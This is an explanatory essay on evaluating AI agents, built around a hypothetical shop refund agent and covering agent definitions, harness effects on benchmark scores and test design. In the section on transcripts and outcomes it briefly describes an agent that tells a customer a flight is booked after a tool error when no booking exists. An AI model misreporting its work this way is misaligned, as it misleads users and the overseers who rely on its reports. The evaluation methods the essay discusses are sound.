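# Evaluating AI agents in representative contexts: what it means, what it shows and how it supports trust

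## What it means to evaluate an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools and reacting to the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, do research and operate other programs. Evaluating an agent means measuring how well the whole system does a particular job under conditions close to those in which people will rely on it. Testers of earlier language models could mostly send a question and mark the answer. Agents also take actions, such as editing files, moving money and sending messages, so testers have to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

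### One refund, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes in the chat that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for her $64 back.

Her message goes to the agent harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness combines the shop's instructions, a list of available tools and her message into one text and sends it to the model. This is a foundation model, which its developer trained for many uses, and it has no information about this shop beyond that text. Its first output is a short structured request to run the tool that verifies her identity. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, and this loop repeats until the job is done. On the next passes the model requests the order record (one kettle, $64, delivered nine days ago), then the refund policy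 (damaged goods within 30 days, nothing above $100 without a human), then the refund itself, and the payment system moves $64. The model then requests a confirmation email and writes two sentences to the customer, and the harness closes the ticket.

The growing text serves as the agent's short-term memory. Some agents also have long-term memory, such as a file noting that this customer had another refund in March. The agent's environment is everything outside it that it reads or changes, including the order database, the payment system, the mail server and the customer, who may lie, lose patience or send a photo of the wrong item. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper written with the consulting firm Capgemini, divides the agent itself into three layers. The application layer interacts with the user and applies business rules, the orchestration layer runs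 the tools and coordinates the work, and the reasoning layer contains the model or models. The harness covers roughly the first two layers.

The AI developer Anthropic warns in its January 2026 engineering post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that agents' mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns. Suppose order 4417 had also contained a $30 toaster, and the order tool had returned only the total of $94. If the model mistook that total for the price of the kettle, it would refund $30 too much, even though every later step would be correct given the mistake. The policy would allow the amount, the payment would go through, and the email would be polite. A tester who asked the model on its own whether a cracked kettle qualifies for a refund would get the right answer and miss the $30 error.

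### Does the refund system count as an agent?

People who build and study AI systems disagree about which ones should be called agents. The dispute is older than language models. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word's use in AI to a 1973 paper on the actor model of computing, and quotes a 1995 warning by the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings that "agent" might become a "noise term".

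The definition of an agent is still not settled. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which covers systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition depends on what the user gets, and Anthropic's depends on what controls the steps. If the shop had written a fixed script that pays out whenever an item cost less than $100 and arrived within 30 days, and used a language model only to phrase the email, the system would arguably meet OpenAI's definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), the sequel to its earlier white paper, takes a view close to Anthropic's. It treats an agent as the right tool when one can define success without specifying every step, and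 it classes a fully scripted workflow as automation.

Testers have trouble comparing AI agents. Developers report scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks, but Bent complains that each benchmark emphasises what its makers think an agent is, so two "agent" scores may measure different things. Lassiter and Bent add that systems that call tools, pursue an objective over many steps or adapt over time can all be called agents, and each kind needs different tests.

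In October 2025, more than 40 experts discussed what counts as an AI agent at a workshop that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, the workshop recap by Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), reports no consensus. Some accounts define agents by their use of tools, others by their capacity to perceive, plan and act, and some require continual learning. The recap proposes treating agency as a matter of degree rather than seeking a single definition, and describing each system along dimensions such as autonomy, learning capacity and goal-directedness. It argues that a label does not change what a system can do, and that evaluators would do better to ask what functions the system performs and how it can fail.

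Bent proposes both a threshold and a scale. To qualify as an agent, a system must change its environment in ways that others can measure, pursue goals through planning over several steps, and keep track of the state of its surroundings. Bent then places qualifying systems on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity, and temporal coherence, which means consistency of memory, context and intent over time. Some systems are still hard to classify. Bent requires awareness of state to persist between interactions, so on a strict reading, a refund agent that starts every chat with no memory of earlier ones would not qualify.

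For a shop that wants to test one agent for one job, the workshop's answer seems right, because what the system is called does not affect whether refunds reach the right people. The answer is weaker for law, where someone has to define which systems a rule covers. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of legal and policy definitions, found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. It also argues that rules that start only at the upper levels of an autonomy scale would exempt agents that use a single model to plan and act over several steps but do not persist afterwards. Such rules could easily exempt the shop's refund agent, even though it moves money.

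### The Forum's definition of evaluation

In their 2025 white paper, the World Economic Forum and Capgemini define evaluation as the "measurement of an AI agent's performance and operation in representative contexts". It should produce evidence of how well the agent "achieves intended functions, under what conditions and with what limitations".

The white paper does not explain the difference between performance and operation, but its list of metrics suggests one. Performance seems to refer to results, measured by metrics such as the task success rate. Operation seems to refer to how the system runs, measured by completion time, types of error, the share of tool calls that succeed, and throughput. An agent that pays the right refund after opening eleven other customers' orders has performed well but operated badly. A shop would want to know about the opened orders as well as the refund, and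 the success rate would not show them.

Representative contexts are test settings that resemble the intended use. The World Economic Forum asks for tests that reflect the tools, workflows and edge cases an agent will meet in practice. It contrasts these with research benchmarks, which have predefined tasks and static environments. One of its examples is AgentBench, which places agents in settings such as web browsing and games. A good AgentBench score is some evidence of general ability, but poor evidence of how well an agent would handle refunds, because the benchmark doesn't include refund requests. The white paper gives no measure of how close the resemblance must be, so testers have to judge this themselves.

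An agent's intended function has to be written down before anyone can measure it. The description must be specific enough to test, such as "refunds damaged or missing goods within the policy, refuses other requests with a reason, and passes anything above $100 to a member of staff", rather than just "handles refunds". Writing this down often exposes disagreement within a company. As Anthropic observes, two engineers can read the same specification and differ over edge cases, and a set of tests forces them to decide which behaviour they want.

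The conditions and limitations of a test are part of its result. A finding that the refund agent succeeds in 96% of cases is of little use without them. It might apply only to customers who write in English, orders with a single delivery, and a payment system that responds promptly. The same tests might show that the agent fails on half of the orders that arrive in two parcels. That finding may be more useful to the shop than the 96%, because the shop can act on it, for instance by sending those orders to staff.

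According to the World Economic Forum, clear assessments of what an agent can and cannot do help organisations to develop "appropriate expectations and confidence". Because the aim is appropriate confidence, an evaluation that lowers a manager's confidence in a bad agent serves its purpose as well as one that raises confidence in a good agent. The Forum also claims, more strongly, that robust evaluation is essential for building trust, but its white paper does not test this.

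### Evidence, harm and safeguards

Evaluation is one of the World Economic Forum's four pillars, alongside classification, risk assessment and governance. Classification describes the agent before anyone tests it, along seven dimensions: function, role (specialist or generalist), predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. The refund agent is a specialist whose behaviour can vary from run to run. It has some autonomy because it chooses its own steps, and it has the authority to pay out up to $100 without approval. Autonomy and authority are design choices in this scheme, so the shop could let the agent choose its own steps but only allow it to draft refunds for a person to approve.

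One example shows how evaluation, risk assessment and governance differ. Suppose that in 200 test conversations the agent paid the wrong customer three times. Counting these errors and recording their circumstances is evaluation. Risk assessment covers whether a fraudster could provoke the error at will, how much the shop would lose and how likely that is. Deciding that staff must approve every refund above $30 is governance. Larsen's *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, the Forum's own summary of the white paper, says that evaluation supplies the evidence and risk assessment is the process of interpreting what it means for safety and suitability.

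*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) also separates risk assessment from evaluation, but draws the line differently. It defines risk assessment as identifying possible harms in advance and deciding what an organisation will not accept. Evaluation then tests by experiment whether the failures occur, how often and under which conditions. In the Forum's scheme, test results feed into the risk assessment, whereas El Filali and Bedar start with the risk assessment and derive the tests from it. Both orders make sense at different moments. The shop has to think of payments to the wrong customer before it can test for them, and it needs test results to estimate how likely they are. The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook moves towards El Filali and Bedar's order, because it uses the risk level of a deployment to determine how much evidence is needed.

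El Filali and Bedar are less convincing when they call evaluation "decisional" on the ground that its results trigger deployment, rollback or a change in the agent's autonomy. The same result, three wrong payments in 200, might be tolerable for an agent that hands out $5 vouchers but not for one that pays $100 refunds. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, based on what the organisation can afford to lose.

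This work is shared between the provider, which supplies the agent or the platform and tools beneath it, and the adopter, which buys or deploys it. In the example, a software company might be the provider and the shop the adopter. The provider knows how the system works and usually has the engineers to test it. The adopter has the data and knows the setting, such as what customers write in the week after Christmas and which products they return broken. According to the World Economic Forum, deployment environments give the most accurate ground truth, but adopters often lack the resources to design thorough benchmarks. It therefore recommends that providers and adopters work out meaningful metrics together. The adopter also depends on the provider for documentation of the model and its known limits, so it is less able to foresee a bad refund, even though it bears the consequences.

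### Two narrower meanings

Engineers often use "evaluation", or "eval", for something much narrower. Anthropic's post defines an eval as a test in which a developer gives an AI system an input and scores the output by a set rule. The post covers only automated tests that developers can run without real users. This definition is much more practical than the Forum's, which can't be run as a test, because a developer can quickly turn an input and a grading rule into code and repeat the test after every change to the agent.

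The short definition doesn't link an eval to how the agent will be used. It doesn't require the input to resemble what customers send, or the result to come with conditions and limits. A hundred questions about refund law with an answer key would qualify. The post partly makes up for this by advising developers to draw the first tasks from real failures, the bug tracker and the support queue. It also treats automated evals as one source of evidence alongside production monitoring, user research and controlled comparisons between versions. The two definitions are therefore compatible, because an eval in Anthropic's sense is one tool for the inquiry that the Forum's definition describes.

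Work on catastrophic risk gives evaluation a different meaning. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, describes evaluations as empirical tests that give "early warning when a model is approaching a Capability Threshold". A capability threshold is an ability that would require stronger safeguards. The policy's examples include the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy, releasing version 3.0 in February and three smaller updates by the end of May, so this description applies to the 2025 version.

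Tests of this kind try to find the most a model can do. Under the policy's change log, testers should match the effort that a potential adversary would make to draw out a dangerous ability. The shop instead wants to know how its agent usually behaves with ordinary customers. A model may fall far below every threshold in the policy and still refund purchases that nobody returned. The early-warning definition leaves out the intended function, reliability and the setting of use, and it covers a model without the harness and tools that make it an agent. El Filali and Bedar nevertheless quote it as a definition of evaluation at the start of their paper on agents. It fits badly there because most of their recommendations, such as checking that an agent behaves consistently over repeated runs, have nothing to do with thresholds of danger.

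The early-warning definition covers abilities that nobody intended an agent to have. The Forum's definition can miss these because it treats evaluation as measuring how well an agent achieves its intended functions. For example, a refund agent may score perfectly on refunds even though a stranger can talk it into listing other people's addresses. In the Forum's scheme, a risk assessment should raise that possibility, and somebody then has to write a test for it.

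### Tasks, trials and outcomes

Anthropic's terms for the parts of a test are convenient whichever definition a team adopts. A task is a single test case with set inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task. Because a model's outputs vary between runs, testers usually run several trials of each task. A grader is a piece of code, another model or a person that scores some aspect of a trial, and one task can have several graders. An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks with a common aim, such as testing how an agent handles refunds, cancellations and handovers to staff.

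Two further terms, transcript and outcome, help distinguish what an agent reports from what it has done. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If there is no reservation, the trial has failed, but a grader that reads only the last message would pass it.

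If the database shows no reservation, the tester still needs the transcript to find out why, because each possible cause needs a different fix. The model may never have called the booking tool. It may have called the tool, received an error and confirmed the booking anyway. Or the tool may have reported success without saving anything, in which case the fault lies outside the model and a better model would not fix it.

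The cracked kettle case can be turned into a task of the same kind. The tester fills a copy of the shop's database with one customer and one order, and a second language model plays the customer. The Anthropic post includes a worked example, also about a refund, that shows what the graders might check. Code checks the outcome to confirm that the refund has gone through and the ticket is resolved. Other code checks the transcript to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A language model with written criteria judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. These checks can disagree, because an agent might refund the correct amount without verifying the customer's identity. A test of the outcome alone would count that as a success.

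The evaluation harness is the software that sets up such trials, runs them, records every step and adds up the scores. It is separate from the agent harness, which is part of the system being tested and is deployed with the agent. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating an agent harness and a model working together. A score for the pair may not hold if either one is replaced.

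## Deciding which system is being tested

Suppose the shop wants to choose a model for its refund agent using the scores that developers publish for their models on dozens of benchmarks. Some of these scores come from plain questions with an answer key, which involve no tools, order database or customer. Others come from tasks that a model can do only as part of an agent, so the tester had to supply an agent harness. These results usually appear under the model's name, although the harness helped to produce them.

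The shop would run the model in a different harness, with its own instructions and tools. Whether the published score carries over depends on how much the harness affects the results. Several researchers have measured this effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it, which many of them call a "scaffold".

### Five models in three harnesses

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on the same questions. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three trials per question for each pairing of model and harness. Of the 6,255 planned trials, 5,907 finished. Starace also preregistered the study, filing the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data so that nobody could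 choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

The simplest harness, ReAct, is a loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the same model plans the next steps, carries them out and judges whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a full plan without tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest gap. On the harder questions it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a difference of 28 percentage points. These figures exclude trials that ended early because Anthropic's published software could not read an error code from the company's own servers. The fault mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses, and counting those trials as failures shrinks the gap to 14 points. Excluding them seems fairer, because the fault had nothing to do with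 the design of the harness. But it occurred when an agent fetched web pages after the software had trimmed its earlier history, so the excluded trials probably include some of the longer and harder ones. The real gap is likely somewhere between the two figures.

For GPT-5.5 the choice of harness mattered much less, with gaps of 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but the results on the harder questions contradicted this. The effect of each harness also varied by model. Planner-then-executor raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the harder questions from 69% to 86%, the best result at that level. On the easier questions it lowered the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model in the study, from 46% to 23%.

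The ReAct harness differed from the others in both its loop and its tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Opus's scores on the harder questions were only about a point apart in the two harnesses with identical tools, so the tools may explain most of the 28-point gap. The loop can also matter by itself. With identical tools, and again leaving out the faulty trials, Haiku scored 51% on the harder questions with planner-actor-rater and 24% with planner-then-executor. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the gaps could differ for a business that leaves it on.

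The harness also affects the cost per correct answer. On the harder questions, this ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with planner-then-executor to $1.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with planner-actor-rater. A shop that compares only price lists could easily choose the more expensive agent. Sonnet is cheaper than Opus per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge, but with ReAct on the easier questions it cost $0.44 per correct answer, against $0.24 for Opus, because it used more tokens and got fewer questions right.

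### How a score of 42% became 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The benchmark is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models in shared harnesses to compare them on equal terms. In late November 2025 the leaderboard's team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% (42.22% on the leaderboard's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*) in CORE-Agent, the standard harness for this benchmark.

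The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and told the team that it did far better. The team spent three days checking the result. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted on December 3, reports a score of 78%.

Carlini had also found mistakes in the grading. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a statistical range around those runs. If the three runs gave identical numbers, the range had zero width, and the grader failed answers that differed only by a rounding error. The grader also failed answers based on valid interpretations of ambiguous questions. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight such tasks as correct and dropped a ninth task, which needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The score rose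 to 95%, with two tasks still unsolved, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

Switching the harness from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the model's score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading by hand raised it further to 95%. The results page gives a hand-corrected score only for the Claude Code run, so it doesn't show how much the same correction would have raised the CORE-Agent score. The fair comparison is therefore between 42% and 78%, each from a single run.

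Carlini ran three other Claude models in Claude Code too, and their results make the episode harder to interpret. These are the automatic scores, before any correction by hand:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 came first in one harness and last in the other. The team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The team had designed its leaderboard assuming that models could be moved freely between harnesses, which it now doubted. It asked AI companies to disclose the harness whenever they publish a score, which most did not do.

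### Harnesses that made little difference

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, got a very different result in February 2026. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes about half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR normally uses ReAct or its own harness, Triframe, in which copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before each step. Some readers suspected that these general harnesses held the models back, and that models would have longer time horizons in harnesses built for programming.

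METR therefore tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, it recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

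One possible reason the specialised harnesses did no better is that METR's tasks leave the agent alone from start to finish, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes along. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do something further, such as save its changes to the code repository, even though there was no user to reply.

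Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but Claude Code gave it no detectable lead over ReAct. The two comparisons used different tasks and measures, but the most likely explanation is that they compared Claude Code with different harnesses. ReAct leaves most decisions to the model, while CORE-Agent may have hindered it. METR had also paired each model with the harness it did better in during preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. ReAct is still not a safe default, because it was the worst of Starace's three harnesses for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. METR found no huge difference between harnesses for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, but its data don't rule out a moderate one.

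In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to measure how large the effect is in general. They ran a regression on the leaderboard's results for 18 models to estimate what accounts for the differences between scores. The benchmark and the amount spent explained about half the variation. Which harness was used explained more of the remainder than which model was used. In some cases, a harness built for one benchmark reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

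The analysis shows that an agent score is hard to interpret without the name of its harness, but it does not establish that harnesses matter more than models. Most harnesses in the data appear on only one benchmark, so the effects of harness and benchmark are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that their comparisons depend on the baseline, a general harness in which the model has to write code for every action. A weaker baseline would have made the other harnesses look even better. All 18 models were also near the frontier when they came out, and the choice of model would probably have explained more if the data had included some much weaker ones.

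### What model scores are good for

The shop can't test every model on the market, so it needs a way to draw up a shortlist. For that, exact scores matter less than whether models that do well in one harness tend to do well in another.

The evidence is mixed on whether changing the harness changes how models rank. Starace cites a 2026 study by Franck Ndzomga, covering 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the harness made scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable. Gundlach and colleagues found a stable order on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but substantial changes in order on most other benchmarks. On GAIA, two models kept their relative order only about 58% of the time when the harness changed, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

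Large differences between models seem more likely than small ones to persist when the harness changes. On Starace's harder questions, Haiku's best score in any harness (51%) was still below Opus's worst (56%). A published score is therefore enough to rule out models that are far behind, but not to choose between models a few points apart. In the CORE-Bench table, a shop that kept only the winner under CORE-Agent would have chosen Opus 4.1, the worst of the four in Claude Code. If it had kept the top three, Opus 4.5 would have been among them. It makes sense to keep several candidates and run each on refund tasks in the harness the shop intends to use.

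Testing the model also suits early-warning checks for dangerous abilities, because the developer can do it before thousands of businesses build on the model.

### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

Even an expert tester can't always say which of two harnesses gives the right score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in an adapted harness and 70.3% in the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a larger gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

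ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, runs both harnesses. Its post on an earlier model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. In September, that model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, both at its highest reasoning setting. The adapter run also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

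OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but it uses the same settings in its own products, and ARC Prize's later runs show a similar effect.

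In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects as unfair help any harness that is designed for the benchmark or contains knowledge about its format. He accepts general settings that a provider offers to all its customers, even though they differ between providers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

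Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The 70.3% is better for comparing models that all use the same simple harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on that measure, with 81.2% in Faisal's report. Using the same harness still isn't entirely neutral, because a model trained to build on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. The 100% is a better guide to what Astra can do in such games with the memory features that OpenAI sells alongside it.

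A business that builds on Astra gets that memory only if its own harness uses it. If the shop's harness discarded the model's reasoning after each tool call, the refund agent would be more like the standard setup. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that testers stick to the harness people will actually use when predicting performance in use, and try several and take the best result when looking for the most a system can do.

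Neither of Astra's scores is good evidence of how well it would handle refunds, and an AgentBench score wouldn't be either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. That is one reviewer's impression, but a customer service agent needs the ability he found lacking.

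### Does the application matter more than the model?

If the surroundings can change a result this much, perhaps only tests of the finished product count. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, come close to this view. They regard agents as business software that performs several steps inside a company's own processes, and they argue that its users and the people it acts for have to validate it there. They doubt that a model's general performance, however good, could replace this validation. Both work for Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in validation.

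Benthall and Clark first argue that errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete four steps in a row only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, so it can underestimate how often the agent succeeds. Agents often do recover. In the trials on Starace's harder questions where a tool call failed, the agent still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct and 57% with planner-actor-rater, averaged over the five models. But a tester can't learn the recovery rate from the accuracy of single steps, and it seems to depend on the harness, so Benthall and Clark are still right that one has to run the whole agent.

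Their second argument, about information, is stronger. The gap in knowledge between provider and adopter widens when a third company develops the model, because that company's tests can't include the shop's orders or refund policy. The developer can also change the model at any time, so its general guarantee can't assure the shop's owner about refunds. This would be true even if harnesses didn't affect benchmark scores.

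Benthall and Clark also expect that once a company has defined success precisely and can test for it, it could often replace the large language model with something smaller, faster and easier to inspect. They offer no experiment to support this. Starace's results count against it for open-ended work, because the cheapest model came last in every harness at both levels. Refunds are a narrower task, and ordinary code can handle parts of it very well, such as checking that $64 is below $100 or that nine days is less than 30. Understanding a rambling complaint about two orders, one of them a gift, is harder to reduce to rules. The shop can find out whether a cheaper model would do by running it in the same harness on the same refund tasks.

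For deployment, then, Benthall and Clark are right to put the application first. The model still limits what the application can do, so a shop that ignored model scores altogether would waste time on candidates that had no chance.

### Recording the system under test

All these comparisons depend on knowing exactly what ran. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 96% of trials in March and 91% in June. If the shop recorded only the model's name, it can't tell whether the cause was a new model version, an edited prompt or a replaced tool. The table lists what a tester should record for each set of trials, and why.

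| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, the reasoning setting and the date of the run | Starace used dated versions where possible, but Google offered no fixed version of its Gemini preview |
| Prompts | The full instructions, tool descriptions and any guidance documents | CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have hindered Opus 4.5 |
| Tools | Every tool, its version and any local repairs | Starace's ReAct agents had a browser where the others had a search tool |
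| Permissions | What the agent may read and change, and which actions need approval | An agent that can only draft refunds can't pay the wrong customer |
| Memory | What the harness keeps, summarises or drops, and what lasts between trials | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on this |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, money, steps, time and attempts | METR gave Opus 4.5 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million |
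| Computing resources | Processors, working memory and network access | Code that runs in minutes on one machine may hit the time limit on another |
| Human help | Who may answer questions, approve steps or correct the agent during a trial | METR's agents worked alone, in harnesses that people mostly use interactively |

A version number may not be enough to identify the harness. Starace had to repair two published software packages by hand to run his comparison, and an ordinary upgrade would have overwritten both repairs. Anyone who repeated the study without the repairs would have tested a slightly different system. Starace published the repaired files along with the code and settings, which is safer than only describing them. The test date matters because the agent's surroundings also change. A dead web address in CORE-Bench made a task impossible even though the agent had not changed.

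People can also help after a trial has ended, as the leaderboard's team did when it regraded Opus 4.5's answers. The record should keep this separate from help during the trial, because regrading corrects the measurement, while a hint changes what the agent does.

An adopter often can't fill in every line. The provider may keep its prompts secret or switch to a new model without notice. The shop should write "unknown" next to the item, add the date, and ask the provider to announce changes. If the March and June records differ in only one line, that difference is a likely cause of the missing five points, though the shop still has to run enough trials to rule out chance. If several lines differ, the shop will have to change them back one at a time to find the cause.

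## Choosing test contexts that represent the intended use

Once the shop has recorded exactly which agent it is testing, it has to choose the test cases. This choice can change the same agent's score by many points, and a reader can't tell from the percentage alone that the cases were wrong.

### Writing down the intended use

The choice is easier if the shop first writes a statement of use, a page describing the job the agent will do and the circumstances in which it will do it. The World Economic Forum designed its seven dimensions for classifying agents, but they also work as headings for such a statement, because each one determines something that the tests must contain. The shop's statement might look like this:

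| Dimension | Entry for the refund agent | What the tests must include |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Settles refunds, exchanges and disputes about orders, and refuses requests outside the policy | All three kinds of request, and some that the agent should refuse |
| Role | Specialist | A few messages on other subjects, which the agent should pass to staff |
| Predictability | Wording and steps vary from run to run | Several trials of each task |
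| Autonomy | Chooses its own steps | Whole conversations, from the first message to the closed ticket |
| Authority | Reads orders and pays out up to $100 without approval | Amounts just below, at and just above $100 |
| Use case | Website chat of a US kitchenware shop, in English and Spanish | The shop's own products, policy and orders, in both languages |
| Environment | Customers may be wrong or lie, courier data arrives late, and the payment system sometimes fails | Missing facts, conflicting records and failed tool calls |

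The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook has a longer form, the authorization profile, for recording what an agent may do in one particular workflow. The first section covers the agent's mission and limits. The second covers its users, systems, types of data, languages and jurisdictions. The third covers the actions it may take freely, conditionally or never, and lists "consequential events", meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, security or similar impact. A tester can make sure that every event on this list appears in at least one test. For sampling, the shop should also write down how often each kind of case occurs.

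Researchers often don't state the context of use. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on agents for purposes such as disaster response, public health and social policy. Of these papers, 73% named no geographic context, and only 25% reported a real deployment or even a small-scale test. Papers on institutions and social policy named a place least often (13%), although laws and public bodies differ greatly between countries. The survey relied on titles and abstracts, so some papers may name a place in the full text, but most of the abstracts would give little help to a reader who wants to know whether a result applies in Ohio or Kenya.

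### What has to resemble real use

The mix of tasks is the easiest feature to copy. The shop can draw 300 tickets at random from last year's support queue and sort them by kind. The draw has to be random because staff who pick cases from memory tend to pick the strange ones. The shop can check an existing test suite by comparing the suite's mix of tasks with last month's tickets and looking for kinds of ticket that no test covers. A new shop with no past tickets has to guess the proportions at first and correct them after a few weeks.

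The same tickets show how customers write. Many leave out the order number, send three short messages instead of one, or begin with a complaint about the courier. A simple check is to mix twenty real opening messages with twenty from the tests and ask a member of staff to separate the real ones from the test ones. If that is easy, the test customers are unrealistic in some way, and the staff member can probably explain how.

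For tools and data, the best source is a copy of the shop's own database with the personal details replaced. The copy should keep the mess, such as duplicate accounts, missing delivery dates and products the shop no longer sells. If no lookup in the tests returns an empty field or two matching customers, someone has probably cleaned the data too thoroughly.

Permissions in the test and live systems often differ by accident. A developer may give the test agent an administrator's account to save time, or disable the payment tool for safety. Either choice changes what the agent can get wrong. The shop can avoid this by creating the test account from the same settings as the real one. It can then compare the logs from both systems. If the live system regularly refuses some of the agent's tool calls and the test system never does, the permissions don't match.

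Real cases also tend to be longer than test cases. Exchanging a kettle may take nine days, because the customer has to post the old one before the shop sends a replacement. Timestamps and message counts in past tickets show how widely case lengths vary. If the longest task in a test suite ends sooner than an ordinary exchange, the tasks are too short.

Ordinary faults belong in the tests at roughly their usual rate, which the shop can take from its record of technical incidents. If one payment request in 200 times out in real use and none does in 5,000 test requests, the test system is too reliable. (Breaking things on purpose to find the agent's limits is a separate exercise.)

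Examples of rare and harmful events are the hardest to find, since last year's tickets may not contain any. For example, someone could take over a customer's account and ask for refunds to a new card, or a faulty kettle could start a fire. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests drawing on incident reports, collections of known attacks and experts' lists of risks as well as deployment logs. To find gaps, the shop can list the worst things the agent's permissions would allow it to do and check that each has a test.

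Qi and colleagues also recommend scenarios that combine several pressures, because many real failures come from the combination. The refund agent might handle an angry customer, a split delivery and a payment timeout separately, but pay the refund twice when all three occur together.

### One agent, three scores

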